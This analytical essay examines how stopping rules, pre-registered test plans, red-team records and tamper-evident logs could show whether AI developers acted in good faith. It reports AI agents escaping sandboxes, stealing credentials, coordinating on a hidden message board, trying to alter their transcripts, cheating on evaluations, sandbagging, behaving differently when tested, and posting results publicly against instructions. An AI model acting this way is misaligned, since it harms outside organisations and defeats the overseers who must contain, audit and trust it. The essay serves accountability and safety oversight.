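Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. The company still promises to delay its most capable models in some situations, such as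 when it has a clear lead over its rivals.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Both reactions are reasonable. An openly explained retreat is much better evidence of honesty than a silent one, but it also shows that a promise gives little protection when the company that made it can withdraw it.

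Later revisions added some safeguards and weakened another. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing when it redacts a public risk report. But it no longer promises to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees.

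Anthropic's board must approve each revision of the company's standard, and the company may publish the revision as late as the day it takes effect. A developer with that rule could loosen its standard on the day of a test. A court should therefore find out which version was in force when the developer planned the test, and what results the developer had already seen when it last changed the wording.

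Anthropic also says that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. That is fair for a policy meant to last for years, but it is a poor excuse for having no plan for a particular test. Even a developer that doesn't know months ahead what it will need to test usually knows the day before what it will run.

### Exploration and secrecy

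*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is the most detailed proposal for registering individual AI evaluations. Evaluators would deposit their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before collecting data, then explain every departure from the plan in their final report. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute already pre-registers evaluations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would make registration compulsory for high-risk research and have an authority check the plans. Researchers who broke the rules would then have trouble claiming it was an accident, unless the authority had misclassified their plan. The proposal concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict.

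Carro and colleagues argue that evaluators who register a test plan can still try unplanned ideas, because registration only separates what they planned from what they tried along the way. This responds to testers who object that they can't plan for what they don't expect, and that some of the most useful discoveries about a model come from trying an odd idea. Carro and colleagues accept that their procedure is poorly suited to purely exploratory work, very urgent tests and well-established routine tests.

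A plan for risky testing should also fix which model the testers will use, what the model can connect to and when the session ends. Larch can specify these limits even when it can't say what its testers will look for, and they protect the clinic whatever the question. If the testers want internet access halfway through, they should have to write an amendment and get it approved.

Unplanned findings also deserve different treatment in the two fields. A drug company's unexpected success is suspicious because the company wanted it. An unexpected danger is usually unwelcome to an AI developer, so a regulator should take it seriously even if no plan mentioned it. An unplanned finding that the model is safe is as suspicious as the drug company's success, and Larch should repeat the test under a fixed plan before relying on it.

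The need for secrecy is a more awkward problem. A public plan could reveal an unreleased product or a method of attack. It could also end up in a model's training data, and the model could then learn the test. Models may also look for the scorer, as OpenAI's did, so a plan that includes the scoring script must be kept from them as well as from the public.

The usual solution is a sealed deposit. Larch could lodge the full plan with a regulator or another trusted outsider, or publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word of the plan. Some scientific repositories already let researchers hide a plan until they choose to release it. But a developer with that choice could leave an embarrassing plan sealed forever. It could also deposit five plans with different danger thresholds and open only the one that the result satisfies. Larch should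 number its deposits in a single register and agree in advance when the outsider will open them, including any for tests it later cancels.

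## When should a test be stopped?

Larch's test plan also needs a stopping rule, a condition written in advance that requires the people in charge to halt the test. Without one, they can consider a warning and decide to continue. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and outsiders can argue about whether that was reasonable. If OpenAI had already had a rule to stop when agents moved through its network, following that advice would have broken the rule, and anyone could have seen this by comparing the rule with the log.

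A stopping rule makes recklessness easier to prove, as the limits in the Gelsinger trial's protocol did. For the same reason, a developer that obeys a strict rule even when it is expensive has strong evidence of good faith.

### What the rule should say

Larch's rule might read:

> If any agent contacts an address that is not on the permitted list, the on-call engineer stops all agents within 10 minutes, without asking anyone's permission. If the engineer does not respond in that time, the software stops the agents. Only the head of research may restart the test, after reading an explanation of how the agent got out and the results of a new attempt to escape the same way.

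A test should be stopped when a specified event appears in a log. "Seriously concerning behavior" would be a worse trigger because staff would have to interpret it, possibly late at night when they are tired. One junior person should be able to stop the test, but restarting it should require someone more senior. Developers' published policies are often vague about who makes such decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it assessed used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

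OpenAI adopted a time limit in August 2026. Its monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule for doubtful cases because it makes pausing the default. But an hour is too long once a break-in has started. On July 11, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and had posted credentials on their message board by 05:04. When an agent crosses an important boundary, software should stop the test before people investigate.

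### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Medical statisticians have studied stopping rules for decades, because checking a trial's results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers will declare that it has an effect if a result at least as extreme as theirs would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. If they check once, at the end, they have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop at the first result that meets this threshold, the chance rises to about 14 percent, and with ten checks it rises to about 19 percent.

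The O'Brien-Fleming boundary solves this by requiring much stronger evidence at early looks than at later ones. With five looks, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first, 0.0013 at the second, 0.008 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. The overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5 percent. Under the simpler Haybittle-Peto boundary, researchers stop early only if the p-value is below 0.001, and they use roughly the ordinary 5 percent standard at the end.

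These boundaries mainly prevent researchers from stopping too soon because a drug seems to work. Monitoring committees often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm. Before a test, an AI developer should calculate, as trial designers do, how often a stopping rule will halt the test of a safe system and how often it will miss a dangerous one. But the developer shouldn't copy the O'Brien-Fleming boundary directly, because it makes stopping hardest at the beginning, when the developer knows least about a new model.

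### A rule for 1,000 runs

Suppose Larch plans 1,000 runs and will tolerate an average of one attempt per 1,000 to break out of the sandbox. It stops the test at the fourth attempt. If attempts are independent, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. For a system that makes one attempt per 1,000 runs on average,

P(4 or more) = 1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 0.02

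For a system ten times worse,

P(4 or more) = 1 − e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 50 + 167) ≈ 0.99

Larch would halt a tolerable system about 2 percent of the time and catch the dangerous one about 99 percent of the time. It can check after every run without causing more false alarms, because the 2 percent is the total chance of a false alarm across all 1,000 runs.

However, the rule is slow, because the dangerous system takes about 400 runs on average to make its fourth attempt. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the four succeeds. Larch could also stop the test if it sees two attempts in the first 100 runs. This would raise the false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point and catch the dangerous system within those 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

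A count like this works only for failed attempts. If an agent has reached the dental clinic's server, Larch can't reasonably wait for three more break-ins to be sure the first wasn't bad luck. When the possible harm is severe, a single confirmed breach should stop the test.

### When agents influence one another

The calculation also fails if one agent's attempt makes others more likely. Suppose agents copy each other, so attempts come in bursts of ten. A system that averages ten attempts per 1,000 runs would then average one burst, and Larch's rule would catch it in only 63 percent of tests, because the rest would have no bursts. The rule would also halt the tolerable system about 10 percent of the time, because a single burst is enough to trigger it.

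Misbehavior among OpenAI's agents was much closer to correlated than independent. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR found that more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. They also had a common reason to misbehave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents given the same impossible task may all start looking for a way around it, even if they never communicate.

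Larch should therefore treat unauthorized communication between agents as sufficient reason to stop a test, since it invalidates the calculation behind the other rule. Larch should also limit how long each agent can keep trying, because OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and eventually join the message board.

### Three rules applied to OpenAI's warnings

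Applying a few simple rules to OpenAI's warnings and their dates helps show which rules staff could have followed with the information they had, though it is easy to write a rule that would have prevented an accident after reading about it.

| Rule | When it would have halted testing | What depends on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the fourth breakout attempt in any 1,000 runs | By the afternoon of July 11 at the latest | The count, which investigators reconstructed afterwards |
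| Stop at the first confirmed breach | Around May 26 | Knowing how important the breach would turn out to be |
| Stop unless someone shows within 30 minutes that an alert is false | June 27 | The rule itself, and treating this alert as severe |

The counting rule does worst. OpenAI has not published the number of attempts per run in May and June, so outsiders can't tell whether they exceeded four in 1,000. For July, METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that roughly 700 were taking part in the attack by the afternoon of July 11. That is at least seven per 1,000, but agents had already taken Hugging Face's credentials that morning, though the rule might have been triggered sooner if someone had been counting.

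The single-breach rule would have required a halt much earlier, because an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. The agents were in training runs then, so the rule would have had to cover training as well as evaluations. A halt might also have kept the research model from training further with access to the message board and the internet.

On June 27, responders traced the alert to real agent activity, so they could not have dismissed it as false. If the alert had counted as severe, the 30-minute rule would have required them to stop the run. The rule would also have helped on July 19, because agents read OpenAI's stored secrets more than two hours after the alert.

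### When testing can restart

OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on July 5 and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. A stopping rule that set no conditions for restarting might have achieved no more than this pause.

Before restarting the test, a developer should establish how the agent got out, repair the weakness and look for similar ones elsewhere. It should then check the repair by having a model at least as capable as the one that escaped try to get out. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred failures are therefore consistent with a success rate of nearly 3 percent, and the developer would need about 3,000 to support a claim of less than one in 1,000. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so even 3,000 failures may be weaker evidence than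 this calculation suggests.

OpenAI had already managed a more careful restart elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using for long tasks. It had instructions to post some results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted them publicly on GitHub. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI restored limited access only after this test.

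OpenAI published this account on July 20 and said it had begun restoring access several weeks earlier. So some of its staff apparently knew before July 7 that a persistent model could break out of a sandbox. That makes the July 7 restart harder to excuse, at least if the person who approved it knew about the earlier case.

### OpenAI's later shutdowns

A developer can't reliably stop a model without a complete list of where it is running. On July 20 OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym benchmark from running and temporarily cut off all outbound network access from its research sandboxes. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models that included the prototype behind the attack. On July 28 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated the prototype, but the next day it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light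 use.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that staff decided separately whether each type of work could resume. As of August 18, the largest planned training run was still on hold while OpenAI gathered evidence from smaller ones. The company reported great cost and delays, and its willingness to accept them is fairly strong evidence of good faith after the accident.

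OpenAI had to stop again in September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20 through a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups, and the kill switch failed. An auditor should therefore ask when a developer last tested its stopping mechanism and who has permission to use it.

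By November OpenAI had a new central system, described in its *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. OpenAI has also adopted something close to the single-breach rule. Work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

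### Promises to pause

A stopping rule for a test depends on what has just happened, because a test can go badly wrong before anyone has classified the model. Most developers' older commitments depend instead on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting deployment among the features that twelve companies' policies share. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes further and requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called Astra because it might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

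OpenAI's guidelines of September 28 are closer to a stopping rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, adds that training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, and that each senior leader who reviews the safety argument can veto the run. A colleague from outside the training team also writes a dissenting report, which the team has to answer. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them.

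### False alarms and commercial pressure

People stop paying attention to alerts that are nearly always false. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 runs, one of which involves a real breakout attempt, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Larch's staff will receive about 100 false alerts for every real attempt, and after a few weekends they will probably start blaming the supplier for each alert without checking.

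OpenAI's current system is meant to prevent this by filtering alerts in stages. Detectors that use little compute check everything a model produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. The system sends its highest-priority alert to staff only when it finds a likely violation of a critical boundary. OpenAI estimates that the system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

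A developer will also want to adjust a rule that stops too many tests. OpenAI did this with the safeguards on its long-running model, which were deliberately cautious at first. The developer should record each adjustment like any other change to the test plan, along with the false alarms that prompted it.

Some false stops are a good sign that a developer is following its stopping rule. If Larch ran 50 tests of tolerable systems under its four-attempt rule, it should expect about one unnecessary halt. The probability of running 200 such tests without a halt would be about 2 percent. If that happened, either Larch's systems are safer than it assumed or somebody is ignoring the rule, and an auditor should find out which.

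Commercial pressure is a bigger threat to a stopping rule than false alarms, because a halt is most expensive just before a release. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous to driving toward a cliff and braking at the edge, though the brakes may be slower than expected. Westover is criticizing a way of regulating whole companies, but the point also applies to a single test. Larch should set its trigger for stopping well short of the harm it fears, and the engineer who can stop the test shouldn't have a bonus that depends on finishing it.

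Competitors create pressure too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A policy on releasing models could arguably include such a clause, since holding back may do little good once a similar model is available. But a stopping rule should not include one, because a rival's release does not protect the clinic from the model already on its server.

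## What can red-team records prove?

A red team, whose members may be people or AI models, tries to make a system fail or misbehave. Its record can be good evidence of good faith, because a developer that asks others to break its work is at least looking for problems. But the record often proves less than the developer would like, especially when the red team found nothing.

Some European banks and other financial companies already have to keep detailed records of this kind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* governs tests in which attackers try to break into a company's live systems. Afterwards, the attackers must report which of the planned targets they reached and which they didn't, which routes worked and which failed, any departures from the test plan, and any help they received when stuck. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Outside teams normally need a manager with five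 years' experience of such work and two other testers with two years each.

A red-team report should include failed attempts because they show how hard the attackers tried. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "no way in found" reflects three months of skilled work or a single afternoon.

An AI developer's record needs the same details, and it should also cover repairs and whether anyone tested them. Larch's might look like this.

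| Target | Attackers, access and time | Result | Repair | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's refusals | Two outside testers, chat only, three days | 5 of 60 prompts produced working attack code | Retrained the model, March 9 | The same 60 prompts failed; nobody tried new ones |
| Sandbox | Security engineer with a user's password, two weeks | One route reached the host machine; 11 others failed | Closed the route, March 6 | A second engineer spent three days looking for a way around the repair and failed |
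| Sandbox | Larch's previous model, refusals off, 300 attempts | No escapes | None needed | Not applicable |
| Supplier's network | Security engineer, one day | An unknown server answered | None | None |

### Attacks on the model and attacks on the sandbox

Larch's outside testers attacked the model, while the engineer attacked the containment around it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) distinguishes inner protections, the training that keeps a model to its intended task, from outer protections, the barriers built into the test environment. The paper argues that current security benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections.

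Developers often weaken a model's inner protections on purpose for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Once they have switched off its refusals, evidence that the model usually refuses to write attack code is nearly irrelevant. Before such a test, the developer needs a record of red-team attacks on the containment.

The same paper argues that the test environment must be more secure than the target. If a model must find a flaw in a well-checked cryptographic library while running on an average Linux system, escaping that system may be easier than finding the flaw. A sandbox that was secure enough for easy tasks may therefore be inadequate for hard ones.

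The attacker also has to be as capable as the model that will go into the sandbox. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's Astra model escaped a sandbox during one assessment by using previously unknown flaws it had found. A record showing that an older model couldn't escape would be weak evidence that the sandbox could contain Astra. This is awkward for developers, who need the new model to test the sandbox that is supposed to hold it. A sensible compromise is to let the new model attack a copy of the sandbox on machines with no outside connection.

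Good containment may protect the tester without protecting anyone else. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described a model that was given an accidentally impossible task and tried to get into AISI's own test infrastructure from outside. The attempt failed, and AISI credited the secure design of its systems. That is useful evidence about those systems, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different evaluation, in which agents with open internet access took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. A red-team record should therefore state whom each barrier protects.

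The record should also identify the exact set-up the red team attacked. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) argues that test results can be interpreted only when testers tie them to the sandbox's boundary, its containment, the evidence it captured and the assumptions behind it. If Larch adds a connection for installing software the day after its engineer finishes testing, the engineer's record no longer describes the sandbox Larch will use.

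### How little a clean result proves

Larch's previous model failed to escape in 300 attempts. Suppose the attempts were independent and each had a probability *p* of succeeding. The chance of seeing no escapes is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If *p* is 1 percent, this comes to about 5 percent. So Larch can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent, but it can't rule out any lower rate. This is the same 3/*n* limit as for restarting a test, which statisticians call the rule of three. A rate of 1 percent would mean 1,000 escapes in 100,000 runs. Larch would need about 300,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that 100,000 runs would produce no more than one escape on average.

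The true upper limit is usually higher. If Larch ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the model did much the same thing on every run of a task, Larch has something closer to 30 independent observations than 300. With 30, the upper limit is 10 percent. The rule also assumes that later runs will resemble the test. A determined attacker keeps searching for a prompt that works, and 300 ordinary prompts are weak evidence about whether one exists.

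OpenAI published a clean result of this kind for Astra. Its test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that Astra did so 0 percent of the time. If the zero came from only 50 independent runs, Astra's true rate could be as high as 6 percent. Even so, the drop from 48 percent would be much too large to be luck, so Astra did behave better on this test.

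A developer can make a clean result more convincing by measuring what its red team misses. Larch could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the sandbox without telling the attackers where they are. If the attackers find only six, they probably miss many real ones too. AISI similarly checked its automated monitor for cheating against examples that people had already identified.

### Models that notice the test

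Astra may have behaved well because it realized that OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI's trap was a second flag hidden in the software surrounding the task. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, questions the result for this reason and can't rule out that Astra is faking good behavior. In Astra's system card, which describes its safety testing, OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment tests can show. It also reports that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehavior, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes the zero result weaker evidence of what Astra would do outside a test, though it doesn't prove that Astra was pretending.

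People also behave differently when they know they are being tested. The European Commission requires secrecy in its bank tests partly because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual. A bank can keep the test secret by telling only a small team, but an AI developer has to hide the test from the model, which may detect that the office network contains no real work or that the task is impossible.

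The best check is probably to compare Astra's behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers. If those monitors found Astra exceeding its instructions fairly often, that would suggest the test result was clean because Astra recognized it was being tested. If they found almost nothing over millions of tasks, the result would be easier to believe, though lower monitorability makes this check less reliable too.

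A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's research by the law firm CMS, reports that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. This shows that some models have the ability, but obeying such a prompt is different from deciding to underperform.

Refusals can also hide a model's abilities, but they are easier to handle. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, quotes OpenAI's method of counting refusals as successes and reporting the total as an upper bound. If a model solves 30 tasks out of 100 and refuses 20, the upper bound is 50 percent. This works only when the model refuses openly, because the method counts a model that appears to try and then fails as incapable.

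Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction, because a model that steals the answer looks more capable than it is. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. The models often didn't disclose the cheating when asked or mention it in their written reasoning. A developer's record is therefore weak evidence if staff relied only on the model's account or reasoning. If a record of several hundred similar runs shows no cheating, an auditor should ask who looked for it and how.

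### Repairing a weakness or filing it away

Larch's engineer found a route to the host machine. Larch closed it, then asked someone else to find a way around the repair. If the new model later escapes by a different route, it will be hard to argue that Larch was indifferent to the danger.

If the unknown server belongs to the dental clinic, however, the finding is evidence that Larch was reckless, at least if the person who approved the test had read and understood the finding. The scan report that Larch's test lead ignored is evidence of the same kind.

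The European Commission's rules make it harder for a bank to ignore a finding. For each weakness, the bank has to tell its regulator the cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible and the risks of not fixing it. This would be a good rule for AI developers too. A developer can reasonably leave trivial findings alone, but it should record its reasons before the test.

The rules for these repair plans don't expressly require anyone to attack the repaired system again, but AI developers should. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes regression testing, in which testers rerun jailbreaks they have already found. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is real progress, but OpenAI also knows that 8.5 percent still got through, so its good faith depends partly on its other protections against those requests.

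Rerunning old attacks shows only that those attacks no longer work. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through further flaws in a service the company had just repaired. Testers should therefore attack each repair in new ways.

A surprising finding should also change the developer's view of what could go wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave NVIDIA's framework only 10 percent for how it incorporated red-team findings, because it dealt only with kinds of risk NVIDIA had specified in advance. The assessment recommended open-ended red-teaming, with new risk modeling whenever testers find something novel.

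### What system cards disclose

Most outsiders never see a red-team record, only a system card, which is the developer's own summary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, a developer should report, among other things, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong. It should also disclose how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed in any important way. These last two items are the most useful for judging good faith, because a rushed review or an overruled objection is evidence of how seriously the company took the danger.

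*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards predated the standard and were among the most detailed of their time. They all failed to meet the same seven of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted. Those seven include giving full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities and stating specific conditions that would falsify the conclusions.

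Details of method can change what a result means. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent, an improvement the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so this isn't evidence of bad faith. But a reader could easily have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

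Reporting standards for red-teaming are further behind. STREAM's first version doesn't cover it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, leaves both red-teaming and tests of AI agents out of its guide, *Best Practice* (2026). The guide does ask evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, which would suit red teams well. NIST, the US standards agency, also deals with benchmarks in its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, with guidelines for other kinds of evaluation to follow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says that too many red-team campaigns are held in private and produce only brief summaries in system cards.

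EU regulators can get more, because companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to giving the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and a description of the access and resources the testers had. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. Random selection prevents a developer from choosing its most flattering transcripts, but five is a small sample. If a model cheats in 14 percent of runs, five random transcripts will include no cheating about 47 percent of the time. With 30 transcripts, the figure falls to about 1 percent.

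### Choosing the results and the red team

A developer can mislead readers without publishing anything false. McCaslin and colleagues cite the example of reporting results only for models with their safeguards on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak. They also cite the asbestos industry, which promoted its products as benign although its own research showed otherwise. An auditor should therefore compare a system card with a complete list of the developer's red-team campaigns, including any it abandoned. If Larch's card describes the 300 clean attempts but omits the unknown server, Larch will have to explain why.

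A developer sometimes has a good reason to withhold details of a successful attack, because they could help criminals. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, whose statement appears in the developer's report. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive information that isn't central to the results. Either approach is better than leaving out the finding.

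Developers usually choose their outside red teams, and often pay them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Google DeepMind paid its outside testers for their time and let them choose their own methods. Its own experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports. DeepMind's control over the ratings and reports is a bigger problem than the payment, since skilled testers need to earn a living and build their reputations by finding flaws. If an outside tester considered a flaw critical and DeepMind's staff rated it as minor, readers would see only the staff's rating.

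In the European bank tests, the attackers write their own report, including how critical each weakness is, and the regulator's test managers receive it. A bank may use its own employees as attackers if it discloses this, but it must hire outsiders for every third test. The European Commission's AI code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It's unclear whether one ordinary fee creates financial dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from a single developer probably wouldn't qualify as independent.

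A court should read the contract between a developer and its red team to check what the developer put off limits, how much time it allowed, and whether the team could publish its findings without permission. It should also ask what happened to earlier teams that found something serious. If Larch replaced the engineer who discovered the unknown server with a cheaper team, and forbade that team to touch the supplier's network, the clean record that followed would be evidence against Larch.

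## How can outsiders check that the record is true and complete?

The developer usually writes its own risk records, test plans and red-team reports, so a dishonest developer can rewrite them. Larch could replace its entry for alert 17 on Monday morning, after the dental clinic has called, and the new version might be just as convincing. Software can make it very hard to alter a record unnoticed. Discovering what a developer omitted is harder, and usually takes an outsider with access to the company or a court with power over it.

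### Records that nobody can quietly change

Larch can start with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the previous entry. If someone edits alert 17, its hash no longer matches the one stored in alert 18. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite alert 18, then alert 19, and so on to the end of the log.

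Anyone who controls the whole log can do that in seconds, so Larch should send the latest hash to an outsider every hour. Once the outsider has the hash for 3 a.m., Larch can't change anything it logged before then without being caught. The outsider doesn't learn what the log contains, because nobody can practically reconstruct a long text from its hash.

A trusted timestamp does much the same for a single document. An outside service combines the document's hash with the time and signs the result with a key that only the service holds. If Larch gets its risk assessment stamped at 5 p.m. on Thursday, it can later prove that the assessment existed by then. The stamp rules out backdating, but it isn't evidence that anyone read the assessment.

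An append-only log accepts new entries and doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to expose forged website certificates. Larch should also have a third party hold a full copy of its log, encrypted if necessary, because a hash can reveal a missing entry but can't restore it.

None of this makes an entry true. If the on-call engineer blames the supplier without checking, the log will preserve a bad guess perfectly.

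### Keeping the log out of the model's reach

The model under test may also try to falsify the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Their stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people, but a court that relied on a falsified transcript would still be misled.

Some agents could edit logs inside their own sandboxes. They correctly concluded that these weren't the authoritative copies, and the investigators found no case in which an agent had successfully rewritten its transcript afterwards. Storing the log elsewhere protects existing entries, but it doesn't stop an agent from falsifying new entries before they reach the log. A developer therefore needs a second record made outside the sandbox, such as a log of network traffic, to compare with the transcript.

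OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator permissions on the computers that hosted it. METR's investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but could not rule it out. OpenAI could have avoided this doubt by sending each entry, as it appeared, to storage that nobody could alter using a password from inside the test network.

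### Looking for what is missing

Hashes can't show that an event was never logged. Numbering the alerts helps a little, and comparing the log with records kept by someone else helps much more. If the cloud supplier billed Larch for 520 hours of testing and Larch's register covers only 400, Larch needs to account for the other 120.

Investigators at OpenAI ran a similar check by drawing 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Because most transcripts had small gaps, they estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity itself. This is a good test of completeness, although both sets of records came from OpenAI.

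Anthropic's evidence of completeness is weaker. Its first search missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later, much broader search found all four known incidents again, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic could have better measured the share of incidents the search catches by first planting a few dozen invented ones among the transcripts.

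It also helps if someone other than the developer runs the test. The UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 and published its own incident report in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same basic facts, including that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If Anthropic had left out one of the nine, AISI would almost certainly have noticed. But AISI had its own conduct to defend, because it had deliberately given the model internet access.

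### Six days at OpenAI

The review by METR and Redwood Research is the most detailed outside check on the July incident, but its agreed scope left out most of the evidence about good faith. On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehavior. None covered what OpenAI's staff knew or why they restarted testing on July 7.

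OpenAI also set the period for the investigation, June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package service on June 26, but checking this was outside the investigators' remit. The period excludes the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

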